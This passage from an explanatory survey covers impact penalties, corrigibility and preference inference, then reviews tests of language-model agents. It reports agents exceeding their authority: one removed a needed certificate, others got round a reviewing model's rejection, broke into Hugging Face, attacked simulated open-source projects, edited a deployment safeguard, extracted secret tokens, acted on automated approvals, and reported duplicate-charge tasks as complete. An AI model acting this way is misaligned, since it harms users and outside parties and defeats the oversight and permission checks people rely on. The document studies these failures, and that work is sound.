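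*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests language-model agents that ask each other for favours, some of which are traps that can harm an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the harm rate among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so harm fell partly because agents helped less.

### Whether the research can succeed

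Some AI safety researchers doubted that solving these problems would achieve much. Oliver Habryka, who recommended a grant for Turner's work, wrote that he thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner then asked for the reasons behind such pessimism and listed several that he considered at least reasonable:

- An agent with a low measured impact might be unable to do anything useful.
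- Even a perfect measure of impact wouldn't teach an AI what people value.
- Competing developers would be tempted to drop a penalty that adds costs, and one developer who set it too low could cause a disaster that the others had avoided.

Christiano's objection was more basic. He expected people to need AI for negotiating agreements, improving institutions and coping with rapid change, and it isn't clear what "low impact" would mean for such work. He thought things would probably go wrong gradually, as people lost their grasp of an increasingly complicated world. In his view, an impact penalty suits a world where people have agreed not to transform it with AI but fear doing so by accident, a situation he considered possible but unlikely.

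Turner justifies the research by arguing that catastrophes tend to come from gaining power. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would be dangerous because more energy, material and time would let it make more of them, even if it had no aim of hurting anyone. The same resources would help with almost any other goal. An agent penalized for gaining power may therefore have little reason to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody has told it what people value. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had similarly proposed penalizing an agent for getting into positions where it could easily cause side effects. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes side effects as part of the larger problem of power-seeking.

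This argument helps explain why a few random auxiliary goals can be enough, since power is useful for nearly all of them. The argument does not cover smaller harms such as toxic waste. The subagent loophole especially weakens it, because the agent's measured power can stay constant while its helper's power grows. It also leaves Christiano's objection mostly unanswered, because people might lose control gradually through many systems they chose to use.

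*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a stand-in for the true reward will cause a catastrophe unless the designer specifies that stand-in with an astronomical amount of information. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can still do better than the status quo. This is a reason to limit an agent's capabilities, but the theorem doesn't establish that an impact penalty would have the same effect.

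Lindner and colleagues consider impact penalties promising, but think that existing methods still have fundamental problems with the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight.

### Acting before the goal is known

Part of the difficulty is that researchers had no agreed definition of what a side-effect penalty should achieve. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) proposes one. In its setup, a human knows the true reward function, but the agent knows only how likely each possible reward function is. At a random time the human reveals the true one, and the agent pursues it from then on. The problem is to decide how the agent should act until then.

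If the human reveals the goal with a fixed probability $p$ at each step, the agent should act as if its reward in state $s$ were

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\bar V(s)$$

and discount the future by $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward over all the possible goals. $\bar V(s)$ is the average of the most that the agent could earn from $s$ if it knew the goal.

Suppose keeping a set of old files gives an average reward of 1 per step and a future value of 50, while deleting them gives 3 per step and a future value of 20. With $p = 0.1$, keeping them scores 5.9 and deleting them scores 4.7. With $p = 0.01$, the scores are 1.49 and 3.17, so the agent deletes the files. The scores are equal at $p = 1/16$, an average wait of 16 steps. Keeping options open is worth more when the agent expects to learn its goal soon.

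The proof assumes a finite world that the agent can fully observe. The human states the whole goal at once, at a time the agent can't influence. This last assumption removes one of the main dangers. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in a shared world might prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective. Their formula also rewards the agent for gaining ability, whereas attainable utility preservation penalizes such gains. They do not prove that any existing penalty solves their problem.

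Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in two of the earlier grids, the one with the crate and the one with the pacing person. They drew 1,000 random reward functions, revealed each after ten steps, and compared the total scores of agents with and without the penalty. With the crate, the penalized agent did better for 78% of the reward functions. With the person, it did better for only 49%, and the median difference was slightly negative. They didn't know why the results differed. Perhaps bumping into a person makes little difference to a random goal, even though people mind it a lot.

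Turner and colleagues also note that such a formula specifies how an agent should weigh its task against its impact, but not how to train an agent to do so. They expect most progress towards low-impact AI to begin with a better understanding of how AI systems generalise from their training.

### Low impact as one of five aims

Nayebi uses low impact as part of a design for a *corrigible* agent, which lets people correct it and switch it off. In order of priority, the agent should:

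1. wait for human approval before acting,
2. keep the off switch working,
3. say only true things,
4. have little impact,
5. and do its task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these five aims, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. The weights differ enough that success at the task can't make up for violating the other aims.

The low-impact term is the average change in the agent's expectations about several auxiliary features of the world. If the agent thinks a file has a 90% chance of being recoverable before an action and a 10% chance afterwards, that feature changes by 0.8. If there are three other features and they stay the same, the low-impact term is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2.

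The required weight depends on the smallest impact that the designer wants to rule out. If task rewards range from $-10$ to 10 and that impact is 0.1, low impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task:

$$\frac{2 \times 10}{0.1} = 200$$

For an impact of 0.001, it needs more than 20,000 times the weight. If the designer sets the weight too low, an agent may still cause damage in steps too small for the penalty to prevent.

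Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy meets all these aims. A second theorem covers several rounds and allows for errors in learning the five terms. It limits the chance that the agent will act without approval, lie or have an impact. But its conditions are very restrictive. The safety margin for low impact is less than $\alpha_4$, and the theorem requires it to exceed

$$2B_{\max}\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

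where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task reward. Since the first three weights are each larger than $\alpha_4$, $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma < 1-\gamma$, which means that $\gamma$ must be below $1/9$. The theorem covers only agents that are nearly myopic. Even then, with $\gamma = 0.1$ and ten rounds, the bound on the chance of failure includes a factor of more than a billion, so the errors in learning would have to be tiny.

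The design also includes a meter that records gradual loss of control on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a sensible way to track small steps, but the proven bound is weak here too. Over ten rounds, it allows up to a 98.8% chance that the meter will pass 0.5.

To prevent the agent from escaping through subagents, Nayebi requires every agent it starts to inherit the same five aims. This works when the agent copies itself with a command the designer provided for that purpose. It would not cover the boulder, or a script that the designer doesn't recognise as an agent.

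### What each approach needs from the other

Nayebi's design depends on informed oversight in several places. The argument that people benefit from the agent assumes that the human switches it off whenever the available information makes this the better choice. That helps only if the human has the relevant information. The truthfulness term doesn't guarantee this, because an agent that says nothing receives the full score. On the shared server, the agent could ask for approval to delete the image folder without mentioning that it had never compared the contents.

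Other penalties also depend on the agent's knowledge. An attainable-utility penalty uses predictions of what the agent could still do after an action. If the agent's model wrongly predicts that a deleted folder is recoverable, the penalty for deleting it will be too low. An overseer who can't interpret the model won't discover the mistake, which is another instance of the latent knowledge problem.

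*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* makes this dependence measurable for a penalty that uses overseers' scores. In the earlier example, the overseers' scores for an action and the cautious default differed by 10 in total, so a penalty weight of 0.5 was enough to stop the agent. If the scores differed by only 0.1, the weight would have to be 50. Because the method raises the weight only after violations, worse-informed overseers allow more harm before it is high enough. After $n$ steps, the average violation rate is at most

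$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate, $\lambda_0$ the starting weight, $\eta$ the step size and $\bar\lambda$ the weight at which the agent always takes the default. With a target of 5%, a step size of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0, the bound after 1,000 steps is 5.6% if $\bar\lambda$ is 0.5. If $\bar\lambda$ is 50, the bound is 55.1%, which is almost no protection.

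*The Helpful Agent Problem* suggests that better information can also make a penalty less necessary. Instead of penalizing harmful favours, the researchers gave agents automatic reports on errors that their earlier changes had caused, and one version identified the exact code responsible. The results suggest that these reports help agents keep granting favours but do so more safely.

Conversely, a penalty can limit damage when the overseer can't judge an action. If it discourages irreversible actions, it can also preserve the evidence that oversight needs. The administrator can't tell whether the deleted image folder was a duplicate. A penalty for making files unrecoverable applies either way, so the agent might do better to archive the folder than to delete it. The administrator could then compare the two folders the next day.

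Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. The designer would then need to review only the actions with a large measured impact. But this would miss harmful actions with a small measured impact, such as hiding a message in the pixels of a cat picture.

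## Which side effects people mind, and how language-model agents perform

An agent that knew which changes people object to could delete obsolete files but keep a colleague's only copy of her results. A general impact penalty doesn't distinguish between the two. Before language models were commonly used as agents, researchers tried having agents infer what people mind from how they had arranged their surroundings, or ask them. Language models have already learned much of this from their training text, so recent tests measure whether they act on it.

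### What an unbroken vase reveals

People have usually been active in a place before a robot arrives. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this to infer their preferences. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is still whole, the people who cross the room have probably been taking care not to break it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose that somebody who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on half of her trips across the room, while somebody who does care breaks it on 5% of them. The robot starts with even odds that Alice, who lives there, cares. If she has crossed once and the vase is intact, the probability that she cares is

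$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.5} \approx 66\%$$

After ten crossings it is

$$\frac{0.95^{10}}{0.95^{10} + 0.5^{10}} \approx 99.8\%$$

If the vase stands in a corner that Alice never passes, it survives whether or not she cares, and the probability stays at 50%.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm applies the same reasoning to every feature of a small grid. It looks for the reward function, with parameters $\theta$, that makes the present state $s_0$ most likely:

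$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \ln \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The sum covers every past sequence of events $\tau$ that could have ended in $s_0$. The algorithm assumes that Alice nearly always takes an action when it is much better than the alternatives, and acts almost at random when her choice makes little difference. The robot then pursues a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward its designer stated.

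The table compares this method with agents that use only the stated reward, a penalty on changed features, or relative reachability.

| Situation | Stated reward only | Changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples that Alice has been harvesting | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
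| Train that will need a new battery | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the battery test, Alice started with two batteries. One is left, and the train is running. The robot infers that she wants the train to keep running, so it uses the last battery. Both penalties discourage using it because nobody can replace it. The robot also infers that Alice dislikes batteries, because her actions fit that preference almost as well as a preference for a running train.

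In the last test, the robot knows where Alice started and that no sensible route would have taken her past the vase, so it learns nothing about whether she cares about the vase and walks through it. Old files on a shared disk raise a similar problem. A file stays there until somebody deletes it, so its presence is only weak evidence that anybody wants it. The evidence would be stronger if colleagues had often cleared the disk and kept that file each time.

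The algorithm also needs an exact model of how the environment works and a handwritten list of features. Simulating every possible past is feasible only in small grids, so *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* was a later attempt to extend the approach to more complex tasks, using features learned by a network.

### Choosing what to ask

An agent that can't infer a preference can ask about it. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of an environment into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The agent leaves the uncertain features alone until the user gives permission. Asking about all of them would be too tedious for the user, so the agent may ask only once, about a small number of features.

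In their example, a robot has to switch something off in another room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Two others go through a closed door, each after the robot pushes a different box aside. A longer route uses the door but avoids the boxes. Suppose the carpet route takes 5 minutes, the route past the first box 7, the route past the second 8, and the route through the door alone 10, and that a 20-minute detour changes nothing (the times are invented). The robot may ask about two things.

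The *regret* of a question is the time lost compared with the best question the robot could have asked, given what the user really permits. The robot doesn't know what the user permits, so it considers the worst case:

$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{c}\left[\max_{q'} u(q',c) - u(q,c)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the set of things the user doesn't mind, and $u(q,c)$ is the value of the best permitted plan after the robot asks question $q$.

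| The robot asks about | Worst case | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | User permits the door and the first box | 10 − 7 = 3 minutes |
| Carpet and first box | User permits the door and the first box | 20 − 7 = 13 minutes |
| Door and first box | User permits only the carpet | 20 − 5 = 15 minutes |

The remaining pairs lose at least 13 minutes, so the robot should ask about the carpet and the door. It never needs to ask about a third box elsewhere in the building, because none of its best plans would move that box, whatever the user said.

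Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with much less computation. A simpler method that adds features greedily did about as well when questions covered very few features, but did worse when the robot could ask about more features and still had to choose among them.

A badly chosen question wastes the user's time but doesn't lead to a forbidden change, because the robot still changes only what the user has said it may change. This guarantee holds only if the list of features is complete and the user's answers are correct. For example, an administrator who has forgotten that her colleague is on leave may tell the agent that it can delete the simulation results.

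Sometimes every useful plan changes something the agent hasn't asked about. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh handle this by having the agent ask about as few features as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) combines user feedback with changes to the environment. For example, if a robot might push a dirty box over a rug, someone could roll up the rug first.

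### What language models change

A language model learns from its training text, without specific instruction, that people want to keep their only copy of a file. That text includes accounts of lost dissertations, mistaken payments and broken websites, and the model can usually explain why people mind them. It can also apply what it has learned to objects that no designer has listed.

Agents don't always avoid side effects they know people mind. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was wrongly blamed for a problem with a website's security certificate. The agent found that no replacement certificate was available and recognised that removing the existing one would disable secure connections, but it removed it anyway and caused an outage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026)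 cites an earlier benchmark in which leading models recognised that they were violating a constraint and continued.

Developers try to close this gap by training the model's judgment. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra on a large set of examples of its behaviour rules, including what common sense requires of an agent, and that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. It also trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow a policy on when to ask for confirmation. These measures all rely on a person or another model identifying unauthorised actions. None is an impact penalty like relative reachability or attainable utility, because none calculates how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline.

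### Unwanted outcomes in office software

OpenAI tested its models on tasks in realistic workplace applications, such as email, web browsers and sales software. The tasks are deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task can be completed safely. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor Astra produced an unwanted outcome, with and without written instructions on when to ask the user first.

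| Outcome | Sol | Sol, told when to ask | Astra | Astra, told when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
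| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The categories must cover different sets of tasks, since Sol's rate for transactions is higher than its overall rate. Small differences, such as the slight rise in Astra's rate for misdirected data, may be due to chance.

In these tests, the baseline is the set of outcomes the user has authorised, and any other outcome counts as a side effect. The grid tests, by contrast, mostly concerned irreversible physical changes. A payment to the wrong supplier may change very little physically, and a refund can partly reverse it, but the user still minds. Destructive actions, the closest equivalent of the broken vase, were already rare in Sol.

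Astra did much better than Sol even without the instructions, probably in part because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with consequential actions. An agent that did nothing would have no unwanted outcomes, so these rates don't measure how much useful work Astra completed.

### Agents that work around a barrier

A warning or error message is often a sign that somebody would object to an agent's next step. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model that reviews risky commands has just rejected the agent's action. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round the rejection in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another test, the agent meets an obstacle in the workplace itself, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, mostly when little was at stake. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra.

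In a more serious case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's systems were outside the assigned task, so the break-in fits the old description of a side effect, although the agents were far more active than a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room.

OpenAI says that very difficult problems from the ExploitGym benchmark were central to the incident, and it has since built a test from such problems. The agent has to break into one system to obtain a secret string. The researchers planted another copy of the string in the surrounding test software, where it is easier to get but the agent has no permission to look. At the highest reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted copy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did,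 and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs.

Based on what it observed in the incident, OpenAI has also begun to test whether agents with separate tasks find one another and cooperate. In one test, an agent with a browsing task comes across a message board with instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

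The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked simulated open-source projects, for example by inventing identities and making useful contributions so that developers would later accept malicious code. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a subset of runs that the institute thought likely to produce this behaviour, Astra's reasoning always addressed what was in scope, but Astra often went ahead anyway.

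Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this suspicion affected its actions. The result matters less if Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

### What a reasonable user would object to

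OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work covers more ordinary situations. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, let Sol and Astra each continue from the same point, and had a language-model monitor rate the result from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. A level 3 rating is therefore a language model's judgement of what people mind.

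Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received any flags, genuine or mistaken, at level 4, which covers actions that belong to a broader harmful plan. Astra's level 3 rate is about one in 1,600 tasks, so an organisation that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect roughly six such flags daily. Lower-level flags were far more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

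An agent that works for longer has more chances to carry a permission into a task where it no longer applies. OpenAI tested this with *dots*, always-on agents that run on Astra. Each dot received a first task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final one, and the limits of its authority often changed along the way without anyone saying so. Moderate violations, such as an unrequested edit to a shared document, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of those with ten. No sample contained a severe violation. In a separate test where permissions changed explicitly during a task, dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases.

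### Damage to work that was already correct

Mao and colleagues built a benchmark around the kind of false accusation that led the agent to remove the certificate. In each of its 365 tasks, the agent's work is correct, but a message, file or project note contains a false claim that the work caused a later problem. The workspace contains evidence that the work is correct. The facts that would settle the matter are on systems the agent can't reach, so it should leave the work unchanged and ask for those facts.

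The benchmark then replays a fixed set of later events $\mathcal{E}$ on the state $x$ that the agent leaves behind. Harm is the share of events that fail:

$$H(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \mathbf{1}[e \text{ fails in } x]$$

In the certificate task, the events are 60 attempts to open a secure connection. All succeed while the certificate is in place and all fail once the agent removes it. The baseline is the correct state before the accusation, where $H$ is 0 by construction. This measure has an advantage over counting changed files, because a harmless edit gets a score of 0 while a one-line change that breaks every connection gets the maximum score.

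Of 14 recent models run in the coding tool Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, damaging correct work in 60.06% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make the harmful change, while stronger ones often made it even after finding evidence that supported the existing work. The models more often damaged work they had just finished than work that came with saved evidence from an earlier session.

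Every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that never corrected anything would get a perfect score for avoiding harm. A real team also needs an agent that fixes its work when a complaint is justified.

### Doing the same thing twice

An agent can also cause damage by repeating a correct action. If it asks a payment service to charge a customer and the request times out, the charge may still have gone through, so trying again could charge the customer twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests this in LIMBO, a simulation of six services such as billing, email and software deployment. LIMBO records every action that takes effect and compares the total with the number the task requires. The baseline is therefore the requested outcome, and any extra execution counts as a side effect even if the agent later reverses it, since a customer who is refunded for a second charge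 has still been without the money for a while.

When the agent could find out what had happened by checking the service's records, leading models created a duplicate in only 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still on its way, they did so in 56%. The reason is simple:

1. The agent's request times out, and it checks the records.
2. The records show no charge, so the agent sends the request again.
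3. The first request arrives late, and the customer pays twice.

The agent sees the same empty records if the first request has failed permanently, in which case it must resend the request to complete the task. Li proves that the agent cannot tell a delayed request from a failed one, however often it checks, unless it knows the longest possible delay. When the network itself delivered a request twice, the leading models' duplicate rate was 74%.

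Changing the services prevented duplicates much better than relying on the agent's caution. An *idempotency key* is a label that the agent attaches to a request, and the service carries out at most one request with each label. When every service accepted these keys, agents attached them in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A confession or a chain-of-thought monitor would help little in many of these cases, because the agent had not detected any problem.

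### What the tests compare with

Each test embodies a choice of baseline, as the formal penalties do, but the choice comes from the task instead of a general rule.

| Test | What counts as a side effect | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's workplace tasks | An outcome the user has not authorised | What the user permits |
| OpenAI's coding simulation | An action a reasonable user would strongly object to | What a user would expect |
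| Mao and colleagues | A later event that now fails | The correct state before the accusation |
| Li's LIMBO | An action that takes effect more often than required | The requested number of actions |

SafeLife could compare its boards with what would have happened without the agent. These four tests do not need that comparison because their designers know what a correct result looks like. This avoids the problem of choosing a general baseline, but each test can detect only the kinds of damage its designers anticipated.

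A good result on one safety test is weak evidence of a good result on another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all rankings agree and close to 0 when they are unrelated. $W$ was 0.10, and they found no evidence of agreement. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and misaligned goals, but not accidental damage, and four rankings are a small sample. Still, Astra never attacked the planted string but sometimes attacked the simulated open-source projects, which is a reason to expect similar disagreement among tests of side effects.

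### Limited permissions

An agent can't delete what it has no permission to delete, whatever it knows about people's preferences. But narrow permissions might make the agent less useful. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this from a simulated software company that offers agents more than 18,000 tools, almost 17,000 of which control Microsoft's cloud platform Azure. Annotators picked the few tools needed for each task.

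On office tasks, agents with only these tools scored an average of 13.79 points higher than agents with a web browser. Agents that had to search the whole collection scored 5.39 points higher than the browser agents. A small, well-chosen set of tools therefore helped the agents. But the comparison covered success and cost, not damage, and somebody had to know in advance which tools each task required. On the hardest Azure tasks, even the best models failed almost completely, often because they misdiagnosed a broken application or carried out only part of a repair. An agent that makes such mistakes should not have delete permissions it doesn't need.

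Permissions work only if the agent can't change them. Several of Astra's serious flags in OpenAI's coding simulation concern exactly this:

- While investigating duplicate notifications, it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read messages.
- When a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code, it edited the deployment script to add an exception.
- When it set up an hourly helper for failing tests, it gave the helper every available permission in three connected systems and switched off approval of individual actions.

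In the second case, the rule was in a file that the agent could edit. The agent on the shared server would be truly limited only if the file system itself prevented it from deleting other people's folders.

Software around the agent can enforce more flexible limits. Mao and colleagues added a gate that intervened based on live signals from their benchmark, and it reduced the measured harm by 74%. It isn't clear how well such a gate would work without those signals, in a setting where nobody knows which work is correct.

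### Confirmation before an action

The clearest evidence for having agents ask before acting comes from OpenAI's workplace tests. Written instructions on when to ask cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate was already low and fell much less, from 6.8% to 4.3%.

An agent may ask for permission and then act without waiting for an answer. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, Astra often tried to get the user's permission for an action (81%). It sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), and in some of these cases it recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

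The agent can also lose the instruction to ask. When a long task reaches the limit of how much text a model can process at once, the surrounding software usually replaces older text with a summary. Li and colleagues warn that the summary may omit a rule such as "confirm before acting", and cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against the user's explicit limits. Having the software enforce the confirmation step avoids this problem.

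Whether confirmation protects users also depends on whether they read the requests. The tests by OpenAI and the AI Security Institute measure what the agent does, not whether a real user who receives dozens of requests a day would read them. Zhang and colleagues limited their agent to one short question because they expected users to lack the time and patience for more. Even a careful reader can approve the wrong action if the request leaves out something important.

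OpenAI gives part of this work to a second model, Auto-review, which can block risky commands without involving the user. For dots, OpenAI tested the reviewer on records of employees' work that it had edited so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by removing the sentence in which the user had permitted it. The reviewer generally caught such actions but did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had given permission, which is also when a person's answer would be most useful.

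### Undoing what the agent did

Undo doesn't require anyone to predict which changes people will mind. If the server moved deleted folders to an archive for a month, the colleague could come back from leave, notice the loss and restore her results. But the agent must not have access to the archive. PocketOS lost its newer backups along with its live database because they were on the same volume.

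Actions that affect other people are harder to reverse. In LIMBO, an agent can refund a payment but can't take back an email. Li describes a recent system, AgentRewind, that restores an agent's workspace and conversation history to an earlier point but treats calls to outside services as irreversible. An undo function can therefore cover the files on the shared server without preventing the agent from sending them to the wrong person.

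An agent can also misuse undo. One kind of damage in Mao and colleagues' benchmark is rolling back correct work after a false accusation. This restores an older, worse state, and a penalty that compares the world with that state would reward the agent for the rollback.
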